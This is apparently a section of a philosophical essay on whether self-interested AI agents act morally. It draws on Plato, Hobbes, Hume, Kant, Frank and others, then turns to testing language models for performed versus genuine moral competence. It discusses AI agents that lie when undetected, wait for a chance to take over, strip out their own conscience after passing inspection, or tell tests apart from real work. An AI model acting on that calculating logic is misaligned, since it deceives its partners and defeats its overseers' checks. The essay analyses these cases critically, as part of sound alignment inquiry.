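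## Whether a self-interested agent would do wrong when it is safe to

Complaint (a) is that a self-interested agent will do wrong once it is safe to. An extreme case is a system that keeps a hundred small agreements while it waits for a chance to take over. Philosophers have debated this complaint for more than two thousand years, mostly as it applies to people. Several of their replies rely on human traits, such as guilt, that a machine may lack.

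### The ring of Gyges

The ring of invisibility comes from a story Glaucon tells Socrates in Plato's *Republic*. Gyges, a shepherd, finds a gold ring on a corpse and discovers that turning it makes him invisible. He gets himself chosen as a messenger to the royal court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon presents what he takes to be the common opinion because he wants Socrates to refute it.

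The story supports an early contractarian account of justice. On this account, people would most like to wrong others without being punished, and would least like to suffer wrongs they cannot avenge. Most people can't get what they want without risking what they fear, so they settle for laws that forbid everyone to wrong others. Glaucon adds that anyone strong enough to resist such an agreement would be mad to accept it.

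He also sets a test that separates being just from seeming just. Socrates must show that a just man whom everyone believes to be a villain until he dies is happier than an unjust man with a perfect reputation. In the case of the purchasing agents, the just agent sends true figures to a partner that mistrusts it and lies in return, so it gets 0 every week, while the unjust agent lies to a partner that trusts it and gets 5. No agent that cares only about these payoffs would choose to be the just one.

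Socrates answers that a person's interests include the state of their soul. He divides the soul into reason, appetite and spirit, the part that seeks honour. In a just person, each part does its own work and reason rules. In the last two books of Plato's *Republic*, he argues that a wrongdoer who escapes detection becomes a worse person, while punishment tames the wrongdoer's appetites. He concludes that a person should act justly with or without the ring. This argument still appeals partly to self-interest because, as McAleer notes in *Plato's 'Republic'*, someone who cannot be happy without being just has a self-regarding reason to live justly.

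One objection is that Glaucon asked about just actions, but Socrates answered by describing a well-ordered soul. A calm, disciplined person could apparently still embezzle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic* traces this objection to a 1963 paper by Sachs. According to the entry, Socrates gives no real argument that people with harmonious souls refrain from injustice, and the best defence may be to treat the claim as a bold empirical hypothesis. The entry describes two ways Plato might connect a harmonious soul to just conduct. Knowing what is good might itself motivate just acts, or a careful upbringing might teach children to hate shameful acts before they can understand why.

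Lying would not obviously damage an AI purchasing agent, which may have a single goal and no competing desires to control. Upbringing has a closer parallel in machines, since designers can train a system to avoid certain acts before it can reason about them. But then the good conduct comes from the training rather than from the agent's self-interest.

### The Foole

Hobbes answered the sceptic, whom he calls the Foole, without relying on a theory of the soul. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, the Foole admits that people make agreements and that breaking them is unjust. He asks only whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, since each person has to look after himself. His best example is a breach, such as seizing a kingdom, so profitable that whoever commits it no longer needs to fear anyone.

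Hobbes limits his reply to agreements that the other party has already kept or that some power can enforce.

1. Whether an act is reasonable depends on what the agent could foresee. A lucky result doesn't make a reckless act wise.
2. In the state of nature nobody can survive alone, so everybody needs allies.
3. Allies will accept or keep someone who thinks it reasonable to deceive them only if they make a mistake about him.
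4. Nobody can reasonably stake his safety on other people's mistakes, so breaking the agreement is unreasonable.

A rebel cannot reasonably expect to win the kingdom, and if he did win it, he would teach others to overthrow him in the same way.

In the third step, breaking an agreement counts as a public declaration, but a Foole who cheats in secret makes no such declaration. The fourth step then depends on how likely he is to be caught, and the odds may favour him. When the chance of detection is below the threshold worked out earlier, a purchasing agent can expect to gain by relying on its partner's mistakes.

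Hobbes's warning has more force if the agent can misjudge the risk. An agent that cheats only when cheating looks safe will tend to cheat when it has underestimated the danger. A partner can exploit this by secretly checking some of the figures that appear unchecked. If a lie gains the agent 2 and being caught loses it 18, as in the earlier example, the agent should stop lying once more than one in nine of the apparently safe figures is secretly checked. But this works only while the agent can't tell which figures are checked, and a more capable agent will be better at telling.

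The reply is strongest when losing one's allies would be ruinous. If discovery meant a loss of 10,000, a one in 5,000 chance of being discovered would cancel a gain of 2. For a person in the state of nature, expulsion might well mean death. A program with a backup on another firm's computers has less to lose, and an AI that could defeat everyone else would be in the position of the Foole who gets his kingdom.

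### The sensible knave

The sensible knave is harder to answer than the Foole because he takes fewer risks and agrees that society needs rules. He appears in the *Conclusion* of Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. Hume argues that kindness, good manners and most other virtues benefit the person who has them, but admits that honesty about property may sometimes leave a person worse off. The knave accepts that honesty is usually the best policy, so he follows the rule but "takes advantage of all the exceptions", choosing frauds too small to do society much harm.

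Hume admits that it is hard to find an answer that would convince someone who thinks this way. A man who feels no reluctance to cheat has lost a considerable motive to be good, and Hume expects him to act accordingly. *Hume's Ethics* (2023) calls it debatable whether Hume has a fully satisfactory answer.

He does offer reasons that should satisfy other people. Honest people detest treachery too much to commit it for any profit, and they value being able to look back on their conduct with approval. This explains why people who already have such feelings don't become knaves, but it gives a machine that lacks those feelings no reason to avoid doing wrong.

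Another of his reasons also applies to selfish people. Knaves intend to cheat in moderation and in secret, but sooner or later they meet a temptation they can't resist, and they lose everyone's trust. A person who knows he has this weakness has reason to follow a firm rule instead of judging each case. Software need not have this weakness. A programmer could write a purchasing agent that lies only when it estimates the risk to be below a fixed limit, however large the gain. A trained network is less predictable and might well exceed that limit.

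Finally, Hume argues that even a knave who is never found out has made a bad bargain, because he has given up his good opinion of himself for trinkets when the best pleasures, such as conversation and health, cost little. This may persuade someone with modest wants. But a purchasing agent whose only goal is a full warehouse has no good opinion of itself to lose, and a successful lie fully achieves that goal.

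### Feelings that are hard to fake

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that a selfish person can be better off with moral feelings, even if they are the main thing that keeps people from doing wrong when it is safe to. Because these feelings are hard to fake, the surest way to earn trust is to have them, so self-interest can favour genuine motives.

Suppose a firm needs someone to run a distant warehouse that it cannot monitor. A dishonest candidate would want the job and would steal. If people's sincerity shows in their manner, the firm can instead hire someone whose conscience would prevent theft. The honest candidate then earns a salary that the dishonest one cannot get, even though the dishonest one would have made more from the job by stealing.

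A conscience also helps explain why an agent should keep an agreement once it has received the benefit, a question that Gauthier's argument left open. Suppose purchasing agent A feels guilt that lowers its payoff by *g* when it lies to an honest partner. Lying is then worth 5 − *g* and honesty 3, so A prefers honesty if *g* is above 2. The ring of Gyges would not change this, because A would feel the guilt even if nobody else could see what it did.

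Whether a conscience benefits its owner overall depends on how hard it is to imitate. Suppose an agent with a conscience convinces a partner with probability *h*, and an impostor does so with probability *f*. A convinced partner sends true figures, so the sincere agent gets 3 and the impostor, who lies, gets 5. If the partner isn't convinced, both sides lie and get 1. Leaving guilt aside, the sincere agent expects 3*h* + (1 − *h*) = 1 + 2*h*, and the impostor expects 5*f* + (1 − *f*) = 1 + 4*f*. The sincere agent does better only if *h* is more than twice *f*. For example, if sincere agents convince 90% of their partners, they do better only if impostors convince fewer than 45%.

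Even so, some impostors will probably survive. Suppose a partner can always spot an impostor by checking, but checking reduces the partner's payoff by 0.1. Trusting an impostor brings 0 instead of 1, so checking is worthwhile only while more than one agent in ten is an impostor. Below that share, partners stop checking and being an impostor becomes profitable again.

Frank's argument depends on signs that people cannot easily control, such as blushing, and evidence about how well people read these signs would not apply to machines. A language model can write a warm sentence as easily as a cold one, so *f* could be close to *h* when text is the only sign available.

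Machines can make up for this in another way, because people can copy and inspect them. A firm can give each of a thousand copies a different apparent chance to cheat and then delete the copies, so that none learns from the others' experience. An employer can't do this with a job candidate. The test comes close to giving the agent Glaucon's ring and watching what it does, provided that the copies can't tell the test from real work.

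Copying also helps impostors. A developer who wants a dishonest agent to pass as honest can test many versions in private. If each version has an independent 5% chance of passing, a developer who tries 50 has a 92% chance of finding at least one that does. In Frank's argument, a conscience benefits the person who has it, whereas much of the benefit of a machine's conscience goes to the firm that sells the machine. That firm gains from building a conscience only if its customers can tell a real one from an imitation.

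Even a genuine conscience reassures partners only if it lasts. People usually cannot get rid of theirs when it goes against their interests, but an agent that can rewrite its own program might be able to. If guilt matters to the agent only because it is unpleasant, deleting the guilt makes a lie worth 5 again. Such an agent could pass an honest inspection and remove its conscience the next day.

### Agents that can edit their own motives

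Sekatskaya considers an AI that controls the servers it runs on and can rewrite its own weights. Such an AI would continually choose whether to keep its moral sense. If that moral sense were the only thing stopping it from taking over, the AI might seem to have every reason to delete it.

Her answer develops the example of a "Psychopathy Pill" that stops people caring about babies and might also make them enjoy killing babies. She thinks people with a moral sense would refuse it even for a reward, and even if they were certain to suffer no consequences. In an older version of the case, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee that he would kill them if he took it.

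In both cases, the agent refuses because it judges a change to its motives by the motives it has now. Suppose purchasing agent A gives its partner's payoff 0.8 of the weight it gives its own. Honesty with an honest partner is worth 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4 to A. If A deleted its concern for its partner, it would lie, getting 5 and leaving its partner with 0. By A's current motives, that outcome is worth only 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 5, so A keeps its concern.

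The margin is small, though. A would delete its concern for any reward over 0.4 if it expected only one more deal, or over 40 if it expected a hundred. The pill example is persuasive partly because most people care so strongly about babies. They might be more willing to take a pill that made them care slightly less about strangers abroad if they were paid well for it.

An agent may also lose its concern in stages. A stays honest with an honest partner at any weight above two thirds, so cutting its weight from 0.8 to 0.7 would not change how it treats such a partner, and almost any reward would seem to justify the cut. But at 0.7 honesty is worth only 5.1 to A, so a reward of just over 0.1 would then persuade it to give up the rest of its concern. An agent that looked far enough ahead would therefore refuse the first cut.

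An agent cannot make such a refusal if its motives drift through ordinary learning without its noticing. This is a difficulty for Sekatskaya, who wants AI systems to develop their own characters by adjusting their weights as they gain experience. She expects a stable "personality frame" of core values and ways of reasoning to keep the changes within bounds, but small changes could alter the frame as well.

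The pill arguments give good reason to think that an agent with strong concern for others would not knowingly delete that concern, but they do not show that a selfish agent would come to care. Sekatskaya's conditions for refusal are that the AI is a free agent and wholeheartedly identifies with human-friendly values. A selfish AI fails the second condition, and by the same reasoning it would refuse a pill that made it kind, unless kindness served its present goals. She allows that an AI might only simulate a moral sense, or discard it after securing its rights. In either case she relies on the other incentives in her contract, such as the risks of war, so the AI's loyalty depends on the kind of calculation Hobbes urged on the Foole.

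A selfish agent might still choose to acquire a conscience. Hume imagines a man who could shape his own disposition however he liked, and asks which desire he would choose as the basis of his happiness. Hume recommends benevolence because it is pleasant to feel and to remember. It also wins other people's goodwill, whereas successful greed makes them jealous. He thinks most people would like to be generous but fall short because they lack the feeling. An agent that could edit its own motives could give itself that feeling.

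The pleasures Hume describes may mean nothing to a machine, but the goodwill could be valuable. Suppose the partners of a selfish agent, A, will be honest only with agents that visibly have a conscience. A raises its payoff from 1 a week to 3 by giving itself a conscience. If A now cares about treating honest partners fairly, and not just about avoiding guilt, it has a reason to refuse a later offer to reverse the change. Self-interest would then have produced a motive that no longer depends on self-interest, and A would be honest even if it had the ring.

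This is the most promising reply to complaint (a), but a selfish agent would try to adopt as little conscience as it could. It would prefer one that stopped working just before the most profitable chance to cheat, since it could then collect 3 a week until that day and more afterwards. Its partners would have to check that the conscience contained no such exception, which nobody can yet do with a large trained network.

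A self-interested agent would also choose whom to care about. If it gave every partner's payoff a weight above two thirds, it would be honest even with liars, who could exploit it. It would do better to care only about partners who are honest in return, and it would have no reason to care about people whose trust it didn't need.

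## Whether right action from self-interest is moral at all

Suppose a self-interested agent never did wrong, because cheating was never in its interest. Complaint (a) would then not apply, but complaint (b), that the agent's motive isn't moral, still would.

### Three machines and a lost wallet

Three delivery robots each find a wallet on the pavement and return it to its owner, for different reasons:

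- The calculating machine works out that the finder's reward and the good publicity are worth more to it than the cash.
- The committed machine doesn't calculate. It has a fixed disposition to return property to anyone who would do the same, and it has this disposition because robots known to have it get more work. It resembles Gauthier's constrained maximiser.
- The caring machine wants the owner to have the wallet back.

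Somebody watching would see no difference. In other circumstances the machines would part ways:

| Circumstance | Calculating machine | Committed machine | Caring machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The wallet holds $5,000 and nobody will ever know who found it | Keeps it | Returns it | Returns it |
| The owner has severe dementia and could never return anyone's property | Returns it only if that pays | Returns it only if that pays | Returns it |
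| Handing the wallet in would reveal the owner's address to a violent former husband | Hands it in if that pays | Hands it in | Looks for a safer way |
| The owner has collapsed nearby | Calls for help only if that pays | Calls for help only if that pays | Calls for help |

In the first row, the calculating machine does wrong because it can do so safely, which is complaint (a) again. The other rows show the difference between an agent that keeps a rule and one that cares about the person the rule protects. The committed machine never breaks its rule, but the rule doesn't cover a man who can't return the favour or take account of the violent husband.

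Even if none of these circumstances ever arises, the machines still differ in what they would do, just as a bridge can be too weak for a lorry that never crosses it. But complaint (b) seems to be more than complaint (a) applied to imaginary cases. Suppose somebody paid the calculating machine in proportion to how well the owner fares, in every situation it could face. It would then do whatever the caring machine does in all four rows, but critics would still object that the owner matters to it only as a source of payment.

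### Kant's shopkeeper and Prichard's debtor

The best-known example of right action from self-interest is Kant's shopkeeper, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Where trade is brisk, a prudent shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, even a child, because overcharging would be bad for business. His customers get honest service, but he acts for his own advantage. Kant says that his conduct conforms to duty but does not come from duty, and so has no moral worth.

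Kant explains what is wrong with prudence through another case, in which someone in difficulty considers making a promise he doesn't intend to keep. Making it will often be imprudent, since losing people's trust may harm him more than the lie helps. But he has to judge this from the likely effects, and sometimes they will favour lying. A person who is truthful from duty finds the reason in the act itself. Even if prudence and duty always led to the same act, the prudent man would be honest only because honesty happened to have better effects for him.

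This standard also excludes the caring machine. Kant says that people who help others because they enjoy seeing them happy deserve "praise and encouragement, but not esteem". He imagines one of them so overcome by grief that other people's troubles no longer move him. If he helps anyway, purely because it is his duty, his action has moral worth for the first time. Kant would therefore want a fourth machine, which returned the wallet because returning it was right.

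Velleman counts this among the most puzzling claims in the book. He gives the example of a shopkeeper who would like to short-change his customers and refrains only because it is forbidden. Few people would choose this man as a friend over a kind one. But Kant has a point that kindness leads to right action only when circumstances are favourable. The caring machine, for example, might give the wallet to a tearful stranger who claimed it but didn't own it.

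The Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard made a different objection to self-interest in *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912). Hurka (2014), in *Underivative Duty*, credits him with the most forceful statement of views that several philosophers of his period shared.

1. Someone who finds a duty burdensome asks why she should do it.
2. A philosopher answers that it will make her happier. Prichard thinks that Plato, Butler and Mill all gave this answer in the end.
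3. If the answer persuades her, she now wants to do her duty.
4. But she had asked whether she really ought to do it, and she is no nearer to knowing that.

Telling the calculating machine about the finder's reward gives it a motive to return the wallet. If somebody offered a larger reward for burning the wallet, the machine would have the same kind of motive to burn it.

Prichard thinks no other proof of duty works either. He argues that we can't derive a duty from the good an act does, because "good" applies to all sorts of things and "ought" only to actions. We also can't derive it from the goodness of the act itself, because that goodness lies in the motive, and if the motive is a sense of duty, the person must already believe that she ought to act. Prichard concludes that people recognise a duty directly once they have the facts, much as they see that a three-sided figure must have three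 angles. Someone who wonders why she should give a man a present may need reminding that he once did her a kindness, but once she remembers this, she needs no proof of the duty.

Prichard's view offers no argument to an agent that has all the facts and recognises no duty, which is the agent contractarians start from. He may be right that self-interest gives the wrong kind of answer to why we should act morally, but it doesn't follow that such an agent could accept a better one.

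Prichard is also only half an ally of complaint (b), because he denies that the rightness of an act depends on its motive. A man who pays his bills for fear of the county court has still done what he ought, though he has not done it as he ought. So "Is it moral?" covers two questions, one about the act and one about the credit due to the agent, and theories combine their answers in different ways:

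| Theory | Calculating machine | Committed machine | Caring machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarianism | Acts rightly if returning the wallet does the most good | Acts rightly on the same condition | Acts rightly on the same condition |
| Gauthier | Isn't moral, because it will break any agreement when that pays | Is moral | Is moral if it also keeps fair agreements with those it doesn't care about |
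| Prichard | Acts rightly, from a motive that earns no credit | Acts rightly, and earns credit only if it thinks it ought to | Acts rightly, from a good motive if it feels something like affection |
| Kant | Acts rightly, without moral worth | Acts rightly, without moral worth | Acts rightly and deserves praise, but without moral worth |

### What sort of mistake wrongdoing would be

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has applied the complaint about motives to Gauthier's theory, which approves of the committed machine. He imagines an egoist who beats up a sleeping homeless man for fun and gets away with it. On Gauthier's account, the attacker's mistake is that he failed to follow the policy that would have served his own interests best, much as someone might fail to save enough for retirement. The victim matters in this explanation only as someone whose cooperation was worth having.

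People ordinarily distinguish assault from imprudence. A remorseful attacker thinks about the pain he caused, and others blame him in a way that nobody blames someone who is careless with their savings.

Carlsmith adds that bargaining power has little to do with the features that usually make people think someone matters, such as the ability to suffer. Suppose a machine with no inner life had valuable things to trade and strongly preferred that nobody carry sweets into a certain patch of desert. Under Gauthier's theory, people would have the same type of reason to respect that preference as they have to leave the homeless man alone.

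Carlsmith once thought this kind of objection close to decisive but now gives it less weight. Many philosophers hold that all of an agent's reasons depend on what the agent cares about. If they are right, an attacker who cares about nobody either has no reason to stop or has one that comes from his other concerns. Gauthier looks for such a reason, and he leaves anyone who does care about the homeless man free to act on that concern. So part of the objection is to starting with an agent who has no concern for others, since any argument meant to persuade that agent has to appeal to something else. Those who think suffering gives everybody a reason to prevent it, whatever they care about, will find the objection as strong as ever, but they have to explain why an agent that doesn't care should be moved by such a reason.

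### Origin, justification and motive

One reply to Carlsmith is that people can take part in a practice for reasons other than the ones that justify it. A town may set up a fire brigade because fires are expensive, but a firefighter who carries a child out of a burning house isn't thinking about the town's budget. Similarly, a company might build the caring machine because considerate robots sell well. The machine's concern would then originate in the pursuit of profit, and the company would cite profit to justify the machine to its shareholders, but the machine's motive would still be to get the wallet back to its owner.

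Gauthier can use this reply. According to *Rationality and Deceit* (Rosas, 2013), he accepts that moral emotions usually drive moral behaviour. He asks whether it is rational to act on those emotions or whether people should discard them. Someone horrified by an assault can therefore be thinking entirely about the victim, while his theory explains why that horror is worth having.

The reply works less well for an agent that accepts the justification and would edit out its concern for others once that concern stopped benefiting it. According to Rosas, an altruistic preference must be about another person's welfare, and it must not be merely a means to the agent's own welfare, to be given up if the agent finds a better one. A machine could think only of the owner while returning the wallet and still fail the second condition, because it keeps its concern under review. If the concern would survive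 the machine learning that it no longer benefited from it, self-interest is only part of the concern's history.

Natural selection favours whatever spreads an animal's genes, but it can still produce unselfish motives. Rosas reports an argument by Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson that parents who want their child's welfare for its own sake look after the child more reliably than selfish parents would. Some writers nevertheless infer from how selection works that animals must be selfish at heart. The philosopher Richard Joyce objects that this confuses the cause of a mental state with its content.

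A rough calculation shows why an unselfish parent might be more reliable than a selfish one. Suppose a selfish father feeds his hungry baby only to relieve his own distress. He has to feel distress and then judge that feeding the baby is the best way to end it, when going for a walk might work as well. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, he feeds the hungry baby about 90% of the time. A father who simply wants the baby fed doesn't depend on either step.

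Developers who keep the most reliable machines might likewise end up with some that care about people. But selection can favour caring only where it changes behaviour, and training may never include a case in which a caring machine would act differently from a self-interested one. So the example shows that an unselfish motive can have a selfish origin, but not how likely that is in a machine.

Motives can also change within a lifetime. A child who practises the piano because her parents pay her may go on playing for decades after the payments stop. Similarly, Gauthier suggests that people who cooperate in fair and rewarding activities, such as playing in an orchestra, come to care about their partners. Carlsmith thinks there may also be a practical reason for this, because an agent that constantly works out what its partners want may find it easier to give those wants some weight of their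 own than to calculate how satisfying each one would benefit itself.

These are claims about human psychology. The pianist keeps playing because she discovered that she liked music. A machine might have no equivalent of this discovery, and it might lose the habit of cooperating if its training continued after the rewards for cooperating had stopped. Even where concern for others develops, it may not extend to the man with dementia, since he is not a partner in anyone's cooperation.

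### Whether morality needs altruism

Nothing so far settles whether a society could manage with selfish cooperation alone. Rosas examines the question through a series of thought experiments but does not simulate them.

In the first, everyone is selfish but can read everyone else's intentions perfectly. No one gains by planning to cheat, for the reason Gauthier gave, so everyone cooperates. Rosas calls this a perfect imitation of a moral world, with neither altruism nor exploitation. Its inhabitants would not praise unselfishness, because they would never need it.

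In the second, the same selfish people can read one another only imperfectly. They start to fake cooperative intentions and get better at it, until people who seem honest are no longer worth trusting and cooperation collapses. Rosas expects this to happen once people read intentions less accurately than chance. With the purchasing agents' payoffs, cooperation would collapse sooner, because even reading intentions somewhat better than chance was not enough to sustain it.

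In the third, a substantial share of the population cares about fairness for its own sake. These people aren't faking, so the signs of a fair character carry some information again. Fair people can find one another, and selfish people survive as parasites by imitating them. Rosas concludes that human cooperation depends on a motive for fairness that self-interest can't supply. This conclusion depends a good deal on how many fair people there have to be, which he doesn't say.

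The biologist Richard Alexander defended the opposite view. He thought people are selfish towards everyone except, perhaps, close relatives, and that their cooperation survives because they deceive one another about their selfishness. They also deceive themselves, because conscious liars give themselves away too often. On this account, someone who returns a wallet may sincerely believe he did it for the owner, but he holds that belief because it makes him look trustworthy.

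Rosas thinks Alexander's theory contradicts itself, because it explains self-deception by the fact that people wanted fair partners, and then explains their regard for fairness as a product of self-deception. But Alexander may be able to avoid the contradiction. A selfish person can want fair partners just because they don't cheat him, without admiring fairness. The admiration could come later, as part of the disguise. Rosas himself says that selfish agents value a fair character because it is a safe route to benefits.

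Rosas attributes an intermediate position to Robert Frank and Joyce. On this view, cooperation would benefit a perfectly rational egoist, but real people give too little weight to the future, and moral feelings make up for this. If that is the feelings' only function, a machine that gave the future enough weight would not need them.

The first of these worlds is the most interesting for complaint (b). Its selfish inhabitants never wrong each other, so anyone who calls it an imitation must think morality requires more than good conduct. The thought experiments don't establish this. They show that unselfish motives are useful where people can hide their intentions. That is a reason to want such motives in machines, but it supports complaint (a) more than complaint (b).

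Rosas also thinks a person can judge something to be wrong only if she feels a conflict between selfishness and an unselfish wish that others do well. The calculating machine lacks that wish, so by this standard it cannot judge that keeping the wallet was wrong. The caring machine might never feel a selfish temptation, in which case it could not make that judgment either. It seems odd that an agent must be tempted before it can tell right from wrong, so his claim may work better as an account of how humans came to make such judgments than as a condition on every agent.

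### Whether a machine can act for moral reasons

Some philosophers think none of the three machines has a moral motive, because no machine of this kind could. In *Moral zombies* (2021), Véliz compares algorithms to imaginary creatures that behave exactly like people but feel nothing. Such a creature could give to charity or betray a friend, but would feel neither pleasure nor guilt. Véliz argues it would not be a moral agent, meaning a being that can make moral judgments and answer for what it does.

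She argues that a being must know from experience what pain is to understand what it means to hurt someone. An algorithm that feels nothing can have a list of weighted values, but it can't value anything, so it can't act for moral reasons. On her view, a robot that offers to carry a struggling man's groceries is only responding as programmed, and his struggle isn't a reason for it. In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser had made the related claim that moral judgment requires conscious experience.

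The demand for experience can't be too specific, because a few people are born unable to feel physical pain and can still understand that breaking somebody's arm is wrong. Véliz could answer that they know fear and grief and can work out the rest. Her argument still depends on some feeling being necessary, and a critic can ask why it should be if an agent without feelings notices suffering and gives up its own goals to relieve it, even when it gains nothing.

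Véliz also claims that an agent must be able to feel in order to identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately. Language models have made this harder to believe since 2021 if "adequately" means giving sensible answers. If it means responding with understanding, those answers don't count against the claim, but the claim then assumes the point in dispute. She also says that one can only programme an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. Language models often change their answers when a user gives them a good argument, although nobody has settled whether they treat the argument as a reason.

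Robert Sparrow reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he argues that ethical dilemmas belong to particular people. He imagines Adam, who has to decide whether doctors should keep his unconscious father alive. Adam consults an app trained to reproduce the advice of ethics experts, follows it and sleeps soundly. Using an app to calculate a mortgage would be sensible, but Adam seems shallow for relying on one here, and he remains responsible for the choice. Sparrow adds that moral advice carries weight partly because of the life of the person who gives it, so a machine, which has no such life, could offer only a "shallow simulacrum of ethics".

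The example is more directly an objection to what Adam does than to the app. It shows that he shouldn't hand over a decision that is his to make, but a machine that had found a wallet would be making its own decision. Returning a wallet is also hardly a dilemma. Sparrow's argument is stronger when a machine offers guidance about grief or loyalty. Even then, it gives little support to the case against self-interest, because a machine with entirely unselfish aims would lack a life history just as much.

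Other philosophers don't require a moral agent to have an inner life. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed a "mind-less morality" in 2004. According to Coeckelbergh's *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (2009), they count a system as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it changes state. Such an agent can be an accountable source of good or evil without being responsible for it. Dogs qualify, and so would the calculating and caring machines if they can learn. The committed machine might not qualify if nobody, including itself, could alter its disposition. Complaint (b) depends on the notion of motive, which these conditions leave out, so Floridi and Sanders bypass the complaint rather than answer it.

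Coeckelbergh thinks appearance is what counts in practice, because nobody can look into another person's mind. A court decides whether a defendant acted freely by reconstructing events and judging how he appears, and friends do much the same. If a machine appeared to act freely and to understand right and wrong, people could justifiably hold it responsible in what Coeckelbergh calls a virtual sense. He leaves open whether it would really be a moral agent, and in 2009 he thought no robot came close to appearing to be one.

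This view can still distinguish the three machines, because people judge character over time and would notice if the calculating machine began to keep wallets whenever it was alone. If the machines always acted alike, there would be nothing to distinguish them on this view. Coeckelbergh also says that some reconstructions of a crime are more adequate than others. That is hard to explain unless reconstructions can be more or less accurate about what the defendant was thinking, in which case the facts behind the appearance matter after all.

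Functionalists fall between Véliz and Coeckelbergh. They agree with Véliz that what goes on inside the machine matters, but think that the role a state plays is enough to make it a motive. On this view, the caring machine cares about the owner if it has a state that the owner's loss triggers, that guides it towards putting the loss right, and that keeps doing so when there is no reward. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defends a functional account of this kind. It holds that people can attribute a morality of its own to a system, in the social sense, without first establishing that it is conscious, and leaves open whether full moral agency requires more. *Artificial Persons* (2026) similarly claims that an agent with no inner experience could be a political person. Political personhood requires lasting capacities, which a copy of a language model that runs for a few minutes wouldn't have. The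 same applies to motives, since it would make little sense to say that a machine's concern would outlast the reward if the machine vanished after returning one wallet.

John Danaher's "ethical behaviourism", as Véliz cites it, holds that people should treat machines much as they treat humans if the machines behave like humans. That view concerns a machine's moral standing. It doesn't imply that good conduct is enough to make the machine moral, because a being can have moral standing without moral motives, as newborn babies do.

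### People with mixed motives

Most people who return a wallet have mixed motives. They may feel sorry for the owner, hope for thanks and worry about looking dishonest. Kant noticed that it is much harder to tell whether someone acts from duty when he is also inclined to do the same thing. Prichard simplified his argument by setting aside acts that combine a sense of duty with a kindly desire.

To see how motives can mix, suppose four people each find a wallet whose cash is worth 10 to them. Each returns the wallet if concern for the owner and hope of a reward together outweigh the cash.

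| Finder | Strength of concern | Value of reward | Returns it without the reward? | Returns it without the concern? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 12 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Ben | 4 | 12 | No | Yes |
| Cleo | 6 | 6 | No | No |
| Dev | 12 | 12 | Yes | Yes |

All four return the wallet. A critic who thinks any self-interest spoils an act must say that all four acts lack moral worth, along with most of the honest things people do. A more moderate critic might require only that concern would have been enough by itself. Ana and Dev then pass, Ben fails, and Cleo, whose concern is real but needed help, is a borderline case. But a machine with Ana's weights would also pass. The critic could still exclude it because it feels nothing, as Véliz would, but that objection is not about self-interest, and it would also exclude a machine that cared only about other people.

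Those who think conduct is enough have to accept that Ben is as moral as Ana if a reward is always on offer, even though he would keep the wallet without one. Many people would reject this, and would reject it more firmly in closer relationships. A nephew who visits his elderly aunt every Sunday for the sake of her will doesn't seem to treat her as well as one who enjoys her company.

A defender could reply that people care about motives because motives help them predict conduct, and that once the visits are certain, caring about motives is only a leftover habit. This is plausible for the wallet, whose owner mainly wants it back, and for two firms exchanging stock figures. It is less plausible for the aunt, who wants a visitor who would like to see her and doesn't get one by learning that the visits will never stop. Someone who relies on a machine for company could want the same thing from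 it, and a guarantee of good behaviour would not show whether they had it.

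## Testing AI systems for performed morality

An observer could identify the calculating robot among the three wallet-finders by changing the circumstances until keeping the wallet served its interests. Researchers similarly rewrite moral questions to see what a language model's answers depend on, and compare its behaviour when it detects a test with its behaviour when it doesn't. Unlike with Kant's shopkeeper, they can also read and alter some of what happens inside a model.

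### What good answers depend on

UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, quotes the philosopher Joshua May on studies in which many people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning even to that of the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. May thinks these findings are less informative than they seem. He co-authored a *Nature* paper by Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026) that distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it produces morally appropriate outputs, and it is competent if it produces them because of the considerations that make them appropriate.

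Performed morality is hard to distinguish from genuine morality because a model's training data probably includes every well-known moral dilemma and the commentary on it. The model's answer may imitate reasoning from that data, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. They propose adversarial and confirmatory tests, and May's account gives an idea of what these would involve.

Some of the tests would use cases that are new to every model. One of the paper's examples involves artificial insemination and a half-brother. In a case like this, a man might donate sperm so that his infertile son can raise a child, who would also be the son's half-brother. A model that had only learned to associate complicated family ties with incest might condemn this, even though no relatives had sex.

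Other tests would put the same case in different words or formats. Someone with a settled view of the case wouldn't reverse their answer because the format changed. In one study that the *Nature* paper cites, though, models sometimes gave opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they had to write a short reply or pick from a list.

Testers would also vary the facts of a case. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but is usually fine if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should therefore change its answer when the surprise party is added but not when the day is changed. Testers need both checks because a model that condemned every lie would still pass the one about the day.

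*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) describes generating moral cases across different kinds of concern and social setting, then checking whether a model still picks out the same moral features after changes that shouldn't matter. This avoids having a second language model mark the answers, which would assume that the marker already had the ability being tested. But stability alone is not enough, because a model that answered "harm" to every case would be completely stable. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task by burying the morally relevant features among irrelevant details. Several models did worse than people at finding them, though newer models may do better.

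Testers also have to decide which answers count as appropriate, and moral norms differ between cultures. Haas and colleagues think this calls for a new standard for AI systems used worldwide, and May suggests that writing tests for particular cultures may take an international effort. A model that gives a devout user one answer and a secular user another might be respecting their differences or telling each what they want to hear.

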